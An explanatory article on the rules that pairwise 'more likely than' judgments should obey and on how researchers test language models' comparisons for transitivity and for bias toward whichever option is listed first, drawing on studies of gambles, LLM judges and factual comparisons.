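# Transitivity and order effects in language models' pairwise confidence judgments

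## What is a pairwise confidence judgment, and what rules should a set of them obey?

In a pairwise confidence judgment, a person or system decides which of two claims is more likely, or which of two answers they are more confident in. For example, a traveller can judge that rain is more likely than snow without giving a percentage for either. Researchers can ask for the same kind of judgment from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write a continuation or a reply. If the answers to many such questions are consistent with one another, they rank the claims from most to least likely. Answers that each look sensible alone can still be inconsistent as a set, in which case no such ranking exists.

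Philosophers and statisticians worked out what it means for such judgments to fit together decades before language models, in the literature on comparative probability. Its basic relation is "at least as likely as", which holds when one claim is more likely than another or the two are equally likely. Such a comparison carries more information than all-or-nothing belief but less than a degree of belief (or credence), which is a number between 0 and 1. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* contrasts all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief.

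Suppose a parcel is on its way, and someone compares three claims about it: it arrives on Monday, it arrives on Tuesday, and it arrives on Wednesday. At most one is true, and all three are false if the parcel comes later or gets lost. The person judges Monday at least as likely as Tuesday, and Tuesday at least as likely as Wednesday.

### The rules

| Rule | Statement | With the parcel |
|---|---|---|
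| Completeness | For any two claims, at least one is at least as likely as the other | Monday and Tuesday have a ranking, even if it is a tie |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, then A is at least as likely as C | Monday is at least as likely as Wednesday |
| Entailment | If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | "Monday or Tuesday" is at least as likely as "Monday" |
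| Reversal under negation | If A is at least as likely as B, then not-B is at least as likely as not-A | "Not on Tuesday" is at least as likely as "not on Monday" |
| Additivity | If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C" | "Monday or Wednesday" is at least as likely as "Tuesday or Wednesday" |

Completeness, transitivity and additivity come from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists them together with two minimal conditions: every claim is at least as likely as a contradiction, and a claim that is true whatever happens is strictly more likely than a contradiction.

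The other two rules in the table then follow. For entailment, we start from the condition that "Tuesday" is at least as likely as a contradiction. Additivity lets us add "Monday" to both sides, so "Monday or Tuesday" is at least as likely as "Monday". For negation, we can use the version of additivity in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023). It removes whatever the two claims share, so A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A but not B" is at least as likely as "B but not A". Comparing not-B with not-A also reduces to comparing "A but not B" with "B but not A", so A is at least as likely as B exactly when not-B is at least as likely as not-A.

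Two short questions can show that a model breaks additivity. It does so if it judges "Monday" more likely than "Tuesday" and also judges "not on Monday" more likely than "not on Tuesday". The entailment rule is just as easy to test, and it forbids the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more likely than "A" alone.

Completeness and transitivity together produce an ordering, a ranking of all the items that may include ties. A cycle, such as Monday over Tuesday, Tuesday over Wednesday and Wednesday over Monday, is a set of judgments that no ordering can fit. No numerical scores can fit a cycle either. If the three claims had scores *m*, *t* and *w*, with higher scores for more likely claims, the judgments would require *m* > *t*, *t* > *w* and *w* > *m*, which together imply the impossible *m* > *m*. This is true of scores on any scale, not just probabilities. Three questions with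 two possible answers each have eight possible patterns of answers, of which six match an ordering and two are cycles, one in each direction.

Some of these rules are more open to dispute than others. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, discusses a rival way of ranking claims, possibility theory, in which "A or B" is exactly as credible as the more credible of the two. A person who reasons this way and finds Monday the most credible day will rank "Monday or Tuesday" equal to "Monday or Wednesday", even while ranking Tuesday above Wednesday. This breaks additivity, but Snow does not think it irrational. He defends additivity as suited to a particular task: given several pairs of claims, pick one from each pair so that as many picks as possible turn out true. Someone with that aim who treats the two "or" claims as equal might pick "Monday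 or Wednesday" from that pair and "Tuesday" over "Wednesday" from another, which works against their own goal. Transitivity holds under either way of ranking, so a cycle is a more serious sign of disorder than a failure of additivity.

### From comparisons to probabilities

Any ordering of a finite list of claims can be given scores. Probabilities are harder to come by, because the score of "Monday or Tuesday" has to equal the sum of the scores of its parts. De Finetti conjectured that his rules were enough to guarantee a matching probability function. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that they are not, with an ordering of the 32 claims that one can build from five basic outcomes. Let the outcomes be that the parcel arrives on one of the five working days. The ordering, as Snow reports it, then contains these four judgments:

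- "Thursday" over "Monday or Wednesday"
- "Tuesday or Wednesday" over "Monday or Thursday"
- "Monday or Friday" over "Wednesday or Thursday"
- "Monday, Wednesday or Thursday" over "Tuesday or Friday"

There is no cycle here, and as Konek explains, neither transitivity nor additivity connects the first three judgments to the last. But no probability function can satisfy all four. If we write each judgment as an inequality between probabilities and add them up, Monday, Wednesday and Thursday each appear twice on each side, and Tuesday and Friday each appear once on each side, so the total would have to be greater than itself. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, notes that some probability function still fits the five-outcome case if strict judgments may become ties, but that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also built a six-outcome case where even that is impossible.

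The missing condition is best known in the form that the logician Dana Scott gave it in 1964. Suppose each claim on one list is paired with a claim on another, and the same number of claims come true on each list whatever happens. Then nobody may judge every claim on the first list at least as likely as its partner on the second, and one of them strictly more likely. The four judgments above break this condition, because the favoured and rejected claims always come true in equal numbers. Two of each are true if the parcel comes on Monday, one of each if it comes on Tuesday, and the numbers are equal for the other days too. Together with completeness and the two minimal conditions, Scott's condition is necessary and sufficient for a matching probability function on a finite set. It also makes a separate transitivity condition unnecessary, as Suppes (1974) shows in *The Measurement of Belief*: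 the lists A, B, C and B, C, A contain the same claims, so someone who judges A at least as likely as B, and B at least as likely as C, cannot judge C strictly more likely than A. Heifetz and Mongin (1998) attribute both the missing condition and the counterexample to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, and Snow notes that Scott himself deferred to their priority.

Suppes saw a practical problem with testing these rules. One can check completeness with pairs of claims and transitivity with triples, but Scott's condition involves larger and larger groups as the number of claims grows. Ten basic outcomes already yield 1,024 compound claims and over half a million pairs. An experiment that asks a model only about pairs and triples can therefore show that no probability function fits its answers, but it can't show that one does.

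Even when a probability function matches a set of comparisons, it is usually not the only one that does. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, a claim ranks above its own negation, below certainty and above impossibility whether its probability is 2/3 or 3/5, so the comparisons are identical. Determining the number more precisely requires comparisons with events of known probability. If "the parcel arrives on Monday" seems more likely than drawing a winning ticket when 30 out of 100 win, but less likely than when 31 win, its probability lies between 0.30 and 0.31. De Finetti's early derivation of numerical probabilities relied on a supply of equally likely events like these, and later authors suggested imaginary coin tosses. Suppes objected that thinking about sequences of coin flips doesn't help a patient decide whether to have major surgery.

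### Why some philosophers start from comparisons

In 1940 the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote that comparisons such as "more likely than" express "the primordial intuition of probability", and he treated numerical probabilities as constructed from them. Ibeling and colleagues quote the passage and trace similar views to Keynes and de Finetti. The position is now called comparativism, which Elliott (2020), in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, defines as the view that facts about degrees of belief hold in virtue of facts about comparisons. On this view, a number such as 0.7 is a convenient way to represent a position in a ranking.

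People can say directly which of two things they find more likely, but most would struggle to say whether their confidence is 0.62 or 0.64. Ibeling and colleagues add that comparative judgments appear to be more reliable than point estimates and more stable over time. Comparisons can also represent a lack of opinion, which precise numbers can't. Konek considers whether copper will pass a certain price by a certain year, and whether nickel will pass another. He has no opinion about which is more likely, which is different from being equally confident in both. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, but a set of comparisons can leave the pair out. Some philosophers hold that such gaps are the right response to limited evidence. Stefánsson (2016) argues that comparative beliefs are psychologically real in a way that numerical ones are not, and that rationality's basic requirements apply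 to the comparisons, while the probability axioms for numbers are secondary.

An obvious objection to comparativism is that numbers seem to carry information that rankings lack. Someone whose confidence in a claim is 2/3 is twice as confident in it as in its negation, while someone at 3/5 is only one and a half times as confident. Both rank the claim above its negation, so if that difference is real, the ranking misses it. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a draft paper, develops a version of this point. It derives probabilities from comparisons and preferences together, and argues that under certain conditions these probabilities contain more meaningful information than the comparisons do. Another objection is that comparativism has traditionally required people to be far more coherent than they are. Elliott treats this as a real problem and uses an idea of Frank Ramsey's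 to weaken the coherence conditions.

The consistency of a language model's answers matters to that second worry. If degrees of belief exist only in virtue of orderly comparisons, as comparativists hold, then a model whose comparisons run in cycles has no probabilistic degrees of belief across those claims, even if it writes a percentage on request. Someone who takes the numbers as basic can attribute the same cycles to noise in how the model turns an underlying number into an answer. So the experimental results matter more to the comparativist, whether or not the comparisons turn out to be consistent. Consistent comparisons over a rich enough set of claims would be enough for a comparativist to speak of a model's degrees of belief, if a model has beliefs at all. One can test the answers for consistency without settling whether it does.

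### What experiments compare

Experimenters ask language models to make four kinds of comparison. Only one kind, judging which of two claims is more likely, is directly subject to every rule in the table.

Researchers can also ask a model which of two answers it is more confident in, such as its answers about the capital of Australia and the boiling point of ethanol. This can be read as a comparison between two claims, "the first answer is correct" and "the second answer is correct". On that reading, the transitivity rule still applies, provided the answers stay fixed. If the model writes a new answer each time, the claims change from one comparison to the next, and an apparent cycle may reflect only that. Goodman (2024) argues that "confident", in its main ordinary use, does not track subjective probability. If so, a model trained on ordinary English could rank two claims one way for "more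 likely" and the other way for "more confident" without being inconsistent, and results for one wording are only suggestive about the other.

Other experiments ask which of two quantities is larger, such as the populations of two cities or the rainfall in two towns. Konek points out that a person can expect more rain in London than in Canterbury without having a precise figure for either. Comparing the likelihoods of two claims is a special case of comparing expected quantities, because a claim can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Regoli states the conditions for a matching probability function in a form that covers both kinds of comparison.

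But "which town gets more rain?" is a question about which of two claims is true, "London gets more" or "Canterbury gets more", rather than about expected amounts, and coherent opinions can produce a cycle in the answers. Suppose three weather patterns are equally likely next month, and they rank the towns from wettest to driest as London, Canterbury, Dover; Canterbury, Dover, London; and Dover, London, Canterbury. London then beats Canterbury with probability 2/3, Canterbury beats Dover with probability 2/3, and Dover beats London with probability 2/3. Someone who picks the likelier winner each time gives cyclic answers and breaks no rule of probability. This example needs an unusual pattern of uncertainty, so frequent cycles about well-known quantities would still need another explanation, but they would be poor evidence that the model's confidence in claims is incoherent. Conversely, a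 clean ranking of cities by population shows that the model's answers about population are orderly, but not how sure it is of any of them.

Judgments of quality or moral worth are less closely related to confidence judgments. An LLM judge is a language model used to decide which of two texts is better, and experimenters also ask models which of two actions is more acceptable. Completeness and transitivity have natural counterparts for these judgments, but the rules about "or" and "not" do not. For example, adding an alternative to a claim can never make it less likely, but adding a paragraph to an essay can make it worse. A model's choices among essays may also form a cycle because it judges one pair on accuracy and another on style, which cannot explain a cycle when the model compares only likelihood. Both kinds of judgment still involve choosing between two options, so a model that tends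 to pick whichever essay comes first may do the same with two-option questions in general. This is a good reason to look for the tendency in questions about likelihood, but only experiments on likelihood can measure its size there.

Questions about bets blur these categories. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage held that being more confident in one claim than another is, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on the first to a dollar bet on the second. Other philosophers disagree, and Konek gives their example of two people in a state of nirvana who are indifferent to every prospect but could still disagree about what is likely. A prompt that asks a model which bet it would take measures a preference, which is evidence of what the model considers likely only if we assume it chooses the bet it thinks has the better chance of winning.

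### Ties, missing opinions and broken rules

A tie between Monday and Tuesday means that each is "at least as likely as" the other, while a missing opinion means that the relation holds in neither direction. Regoli also describes a partial opinion, in which an expert is sure that one event is not more probable than another but has not yet decided whether it is less probable or equally probable.

A gap breaks completeness by definition, and it can also break other rules by omission alone. Konek imagines a game-show contestant who thinks a car is more likely to be behind door *a* than door *b*, and behind *b* than *c*, but who has no view on combinations of doors. Additivity requires the contestant to rank "*a* or *c*" above "*b* or *c*", so the contestant fails the rule without asserting anything that contradicts it. This affects how to read the older evidence about people, since Regoli observes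 that most published examples of human "inconsistency" with de Finetti's axioms seem to depend on the demand for completeness.

Gaps also have an accepted mathematical description, which uses a set of probability functions instead of one. One claim counts as at least as likely as another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability. If one function gives Monday 0.4 and Tuesday 0.3, another gives Monday 0.3 and Tuesday 0.4, and both give Wednesday 0.1, then Monday and Tuesday each rank above Wednesday but are not ranked against each other.

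A question that offers only two options can't reveal that a model considers the three days equally likely or has no view about them. The model must still pick a day each time, and if the picks are arbitrary they will sometimes form a cycle, although no underlying judgment has broken a rule. Snow deals with the same difficulty in his picking task by having the subject show their work, so that an observer can tell a real selection from a tie settled at random. An experimenter can also offer "equally likely" and "no opinion" as answers, though a model may well use the two interchangeably.

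A better way to distinguish a tie from a lack of opinion is to change one side of the pair slightly. If a delivery is equally likely on Monday and Tuesday, then "Tuesday, or Wednesday before nine in the morning" must be more likely than Monday, as long as an early Wednesday delivery has any chance. Someone who has no opinion about Monday and Tuesday may still have none after the change.

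## How can transitivity be tested when a model's answers vary?

Transitivity is a rule about settled judgments, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks, and a sampling procedure picks the next one. If "Monday" has probability 0.7 and "Tuesday" 0.3, about three runs in ten will produce "Tuesday". A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens these probabilities, and at temperature 0 the procedure always picks the most likely token.

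Psychologists faced the same problem because people also change their answers when a question is repeated. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe two steps, which they take from the psychologist Duncan Luce. The first is to restate transitivity in terms of probabilities, and the second is to test that restatement with suitable statistics. For a language model, both steps start from the choice probability, the probability that the model picks one item over another.

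### Four ways to obtain a choice

The simplest method is to ask once and record the answer, but this hides how strongly the model favours that answer. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, give the example of a model that chooses between two brands of nappies and always outputs the likelier one. If a price cut raises its probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the recorded choice flips. If the price cut raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.49, the recorded choice stays the same, although the change is 24 times as large. A single answer of "Monday" could likewise come from nearly even odds or from a firm choice, and three single answers that form a cycle may just be noise.

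Asking a model the same question many times gives an estimate of its choice probability. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, but it is slow and imprecise. With 20 runs and a true rate of one half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Repeating an identical prompt also shows only the variation from sampling, not whether the answer would change with the order of the claims or the wording.

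Researchers with access to token probabilities don't need to sample repeatedly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse, labelled the options 1 and 2, and told the models to reply with only a number. They then read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token and rescaled them to add up to 1. One query gives the quantity that repeated sampling approximates, and the same prompt always gives the same value. The method ignores every other token, which had little effect here because the two labels held at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. The labels may hold less of it in other studies. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the first token was sometimes "As", the start of a refusal such as "As an AI model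 I cannot".

A first-token reading is also taken before the model writes any reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that models reach different conclusions when they can elaborate first. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) avoided this by having reasoning models write up to 512 tokens about a multiple-choice question, ending with "Answer:" and a letter, and taking the letters' probabilities at that last position.

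A reading taken after the model has reasoned depends on the reasoning it has just written. Suppose seven in ten reasoning texts support Monday and three support Tuesday, and each makes its conclusion almost certain. Any single reading will then be close to 1 or 0, although the choice probability is 0.7. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of such readings over many runs equals the rate at which the model picks each option, provided that the sampling follows the model's own probabilities. In their experiment with simulated shoppers, averaging token probabilities took about a twentieth of the computation that counting choices did. But if every reading is nearly 0 or 1, averaging them is almost the same as counting answers and no longer saves computation.

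None of these methods measures how likely the model considers a claim. If a coherent forecaster gives a delivery a 0.6 chance of arriving on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, they should answer "Monday" every time they are asked which is more likely, so the choice probability should be 1. A system that imitates the forecast's odds would answer "Monday" only 60% of the time. *Position: Express Your Doubts* argues that different training stages and uses of language models call for different, possibly conflicting, output probabilities, and it opposes treating output probabilities as probabilities of events in the world. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek answered prompts about dice and cards appropriately, but their token probabilities did not match the true odds. A choice probability of 0.9 for Monday over Tuesday therefore shows how regularly the model picks Monday in that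 prompt, but little about how likely the model considers a Monday delivery.

### Three tests

P(A over B) is the probability that a model picks A when choosing between A and B. If those are the only two permitted answers, P(B over A) is 1 − P(A over B).

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is also at least 1/2. It holds exactly when the majority choices form an ordering. We can then think of the model's answers as one fixed ordering plus errors that occur at most half the time on any pair.

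Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same two conditions but demands that P(A over C) be at least as large as the larger of the other two rates. The idea is that A and C are further apart than either is from B, so the choice between them should be the easiest. The Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one score, satisfies this condition, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain. If the scores are *a* and *b*, it predicts that

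P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states more generally that strong stochastic transitivity must hold in any model where each item has one score and choices vary only because of independent noise of the same kind on every score. A clear violation therefore rules out all such models. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that P(A over C) be at least as large as the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C). *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies this version to roundworms choosing between odours.

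The mixture of orderings drops the assumption of a single ranking. Each answer comes from some ordering, drawn at random from several, and each of those orderings is consistent in itself. This leads to the inequality

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

To see why, take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". No ordering can contain all three, so at most two hold in any one draw, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Replacing P(C over A) with 1 − P(A over C) gives the inequality, which must hold however we assign the letters to the items. For up to five items, any rates that satisfy all these inequalities can come from a mixture of orderings. Larger sets need further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues, who had seven items, checked directly whether a model's rates could be a weighted average of the 5,040 possible orderings.

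The tests can disagree, as the table shows.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | passes | passes | passes |

The first row comes from an equal mixture of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, the same pattern as the three equally likely rainfall rankings of London, Canterbury and Dover. The sum in the inequality is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the row passes the mixture test. It fails weak transitivity because the majority choices form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate these numbers with an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place closest to that day's classroom. Every choice follows a ranking by distance,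 but a student who counts the choices over several weeks finds a cycle.

In the second row, all three rates favour the ordering ABC, so weak transitivity holds. The rates fail the mixture test, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2. If A is above B in 90% of draws and B is above C in 90%, both must be true in at least 80%, and A is above C in all of those. No mixture can therefore produce a rate of 0.6 for A over C. That rate is also below 0.9, which breaks strong transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model would predict about 0.99, because the two gaps in score add up.

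Regenwetter and colleagues prefer the mixture test to the test of weak transitivity, and the adviser example is a good reason not to call every majority cycle irrational. But a model can pass the mixture test without having a stable ordering of confidence. An equal mixture of ABC and its exact reverse passes, with a rate of one half on every pair, and so does a model that answers at random. Weak transitivity together with rates well away from one half would be better evidence of a stable ordering.

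### Chance, near-ties and cycle counts

Two of the eight possible answer patterns for three pairs are cycles, so a respondent who flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle 25% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses this baseline to test whether female fish choosing among three males were transitive more often than the 75% expected by chance. With more items, random guesses still make 25% of triples cyclic on average, but they are much less likely to avoid cycles altogether. Only 120 of the 1,024 possible answer patterns for five items, or about 12%, are free of cycles, and for seven items Wasson and colleagues put the figure at 0.24%.

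Counting cycles is a popular but poor measure of intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 by size but makes one mistake. Putting 0 above 2 creates one cycle, while putting 0 above 101 creates 100. The same problem appeared in their experiment, in which 18 students chose between gambles in three sets, 20 times for each pair. Only two of the resulting 54 data sets significantly violated the mixture test. Those two contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but twelve data sets that did not significantly violate the test contained more than 29.

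A count of cycles also gives a near-tie the same weight as a strong reversal. If a model always picks A over B and B over C, a rate of 0.49 for A over C makes a cycle, and so does a rate of 0, although 0.49 is nearly a tie and 0 completely contradicts the other two answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a graded measure for this reason. For each pair in a triple, the measure uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict the choice probability from the other two pairs, then averages the three distances between predicted and observed probabilities. In the paper's study of LLM judges comparing written responses, two groups of chatbots had the same share of cycles but different graded scores. The measure assumes one score per item, so rates of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C would count as inconsistent even though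 they contain no cycle.

Near-ties also cause statistical problems. When true rates are close to one half, a small sample can easily land on the wrong side, and Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of weak transitivity may then raise false alarms very often. Finding no significant violation does not prove transitivity either. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that the usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small or noisy experiment tends not to reject it. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. With three items and 20 comparisons per pair, its formula gives a significant result at the usual 5% level if 15 of the 20 choices on every pair favour the same ordering, but not if only 14 do. This threshold is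 a large-sample approximation, and the paper's simulations use between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair.

### Gambles and Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, ran a full test of this kind on ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open models. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or "instruct" versions, trained further to follow users' requests. The models chose between gambles from experiments on people. In one set, the first gamble offered a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 and the last an 11/24 chance of winning 4.00, with three in between. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed such sets in 1969 to lead people into cycles. People may choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances of winning are so similar, but choose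 the better chance when comparing gambles further apart in the set.

The researchers used five sets of five gambles and presented all ten pairs in each set in both orders. They wrote each question in six formats, with the chance as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". Ten runs of each question on each of ten models made 60,000 trials. Some base models rambled when left to answer freely, so the researchers ended the prompt with "I choose Gamble" and allowed a single token in reply.

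For each model, set and format, they pooled the answers from both orders, which gave 20 answers per pair, and calculated two Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. They compared weak transitivity and, separately, the mixture of orderings with a hypothesis that allowed any choice probabilities. A value above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, a value below 0.316 as a violation, and anything in between as inconclusive.

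Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors showed a violation, ten in the mixture test and one in the test of weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions of the models, including seven from the smaller Llama 3 Instruct. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training these versions received may have made their answers more variable.

The base models may have passed the mixture test without having transitive preferences. A model that answers at random, or always picks the gamble listed first, will choose each gamble about half the time once the two orders are pooled, and rates near one half automatically satisfy the test. The mixture was the best-supported hypothesis for base models throughout, as would be expected if their preferences were transitive, but this result would also be expected if their answers were random or determined by order.

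*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes the second explanation more plausible. They read first-token probabilities from 20 open models, including the original ten, using the same six formats and similar gambles. Base models again did better on the mixture test, passing in an average of 28.5 of 30 conditions, compared with 24.9 for instruct models. Instruct models did better on weak transitivity, with an average of 24.4 compared with 19.9 for base models. Raising the temperature also improved results on the mixture test, which Song and colleagues attribute to probabilities moving towards one half rather than to better-organised preferences.

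The later study reports "substantial and systematic" violations. About a quarter of its combinations of model, gamble set and format failed weak transitivity, compared with one in 300 in the earlier study. Much of the difference probably comes from the standard of proof. The earlier study counted a violation only when 20 sampled answers per pair gave substantial evidence of one. The later one used exact probabilities and counted a whole set as a failure if any of its ten triples violated weak transitivity, however slightly. Of the 6,000 individual triples in the later study, 330 (5.5%) were cyclic, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

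Both studies test preferences between gambles. The prompts state the chances of winning, so the models don't have to judge likelihoods, only trade off chance against prize. Two-thirds of the cyclic triples ran in the direction Tversky predicted for people, with the prize deciding between neighbouring gambles and the chance of winning deciding between distant ones. A question about which of two claims is more likely involves no prize, so that source of cycles would be absent. The results therefore show how to run the tests, but not how often to expect violations in confidence judgments.

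Pooling the two orders can affect the results for any subject. The follow-up included stricter tests that require rates of at least 0.75 or 0.9. Almost no model passed them after the two orders were averaged, but results were substantially better before averaging. This pattern arises when a model chooses firmly in each order but picks a different gamble when the order changes, because the opposite choices average to about one half.

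## Does the answer depend on which claim is listed first?

Averaging over both orders can hide position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of its place in the prompt. A swap test instead compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the order of the items. If the model picks a Monday delivery as more likely than a Tuesday one, it should do so whichever day is listed first. If it picks the day listed first both times, or the day listed second both times, its answer has flipped.

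A flip could also come from random variation, so a careful experiment also repeats the question in the same order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) did this with four small open models judging written responses. The models always produced their most likely token. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47, depending on the model.

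### Leans, flips and labels

Researchers summarise swap tests with two different numbers. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the chosen item changes. The net lean is the distance between the first item's overall win rate and one half. Suppose a model must pick one of two items, and it picks the first one in both orders on a share *f* of the pairs and the second one in both orders on a share *s*. Then

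flip rate = *f* + *s*, and first item's win rate = 1/2 + (*f* − *s*)/2.

If *f* and *s* are both 15%, the answer flips on 30% of pairs, yet the first item wins exactly half the time because opposite leans on different pairs cancel out. The answer can therefore flip on many pairs even when the net lean is zero. A large lean, however, always requires many flips. For example, a lean of 0.2 requires flips on at least 40% of pairs.

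If a prompt labels the items "A" and "B", swapping them changes both their positions and their letters, so a tendency to answer "B" looks the same as a tendency to choose the second item. An experimenter can separate the two by swapping only the letters, or by using labels with no natural order. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points but often left a noticeable one, so the letters seem to explain only part of it. Telling the models to avoid position bias didn't reliably help, and with the labels "(A)" and "(B)" it increased choices of the second option by more than 5 points.

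### How position can produce a cycle

Position bias matters for transitivity because it can create a cycle out of a perfectly good ordering. To see how, we can add a first-place bonus to the Bradley–Terry model. Let A, B and C have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and let the bonus be 0.5. The probability that the model picks the item listed first is then

1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score + 0.5)).

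Suppose an experimenter lists the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. The first item's advantage is 0.6 in the first two pairs and 0.3 in the last, so the first item wins about 65%, 65% and 57% of the time. The majority choices then form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results restores the ordering A, B, C.

| Choice | Rate when listed A–B, B–C, C–A | Rate in the opposite orders | Average |
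|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| B over C | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A over C | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Averaging recovers the ordering only because the table contains probabilities. If the model always gave its more likely answer, it would pick the first item in all six prompts, and averaging would produce three ties.

Position bias can also produce an ordering that has no cycles but is wrong. Suppose the experimenter always lists the items alphabetically, as A–B, B–C and A–C, while the true scores rise from 0 for A to 0.2 for C. If the bonus for being listed first outweighs every gap, the majority choices form the ordering A, B, C, which is exactly backwards. A low count of cycles is therefore weak evidence of a real ordering unless the experimenter varied the order of the items. Xu and colleagues name position bias as one cause of the cycles they found with real LLM judges.

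### Rivers, cities and peppers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, measured the effect of order on factual comparisons. They asked questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and the models answered with a name, so letters played no part. The questions covered ten attributes:

- the atomic number of elements
- the height of buildings
- the population of cities
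- the population of countries
- the elevation of mountains
- the hotness of chilli peppers
- people's social media followers
- the length of rivers
- the capacity of stadiums
- the enrolment of universities

For each attribute, the researchers split the items into a higher-valued half and a lower-valued half, then paired every item with a random partner from each half. This produced both close and easy comparisons. Three question wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each with the items in both orders, for a total of twelve prompts per pair. The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

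Lehmann and colleagues also asked each model for the figures, such as the length of each river in kilometres. Comparing a model's two figures gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to compare the items directly. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave figures that ranked the items more accurately than much larger models' figures did, but they were worse than those models at direct comparison. The scoring may have widened the gap a little, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' program took the one closest to the truth. Even so, the models often contradicted their own figures, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of their mistakes.

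To find out what drove the direct answers, the researchers recorded four features of each question:

- whether the correct answer to "which is larger?" came first in the prompt
- whether it was the more popular item, judged by page views
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest"
- whether the model's own figures put the two items in the right order

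These features overlap in ordinary data. Mount Everest is high, famous and often described as the highest mountain, so a model could answer correctly for any of those reasons. The researchers therefore built a balanced subset in which all 16 combinations of the four features appeared equally often. For each feature, they calculated a risk ratio, the model's accuracy when the feature favours the correct answer divided by its accuracy when the feature doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For order, they reported the size of the effect regardless of whether a model favoured the first or second position.

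| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | Largest of the three shortcuts in every model; almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence with words for size | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Model's own figures | Up to about 1.5, in the largest models |

If a model were right 51% of the time overall, a risk ratio of 2 would mean 68% accuracy when the larger item is in the favoured position and 34% when it is in the other. In most of the small and mid-sized models, the order of the items affected accuracy more than the model's own figures did.

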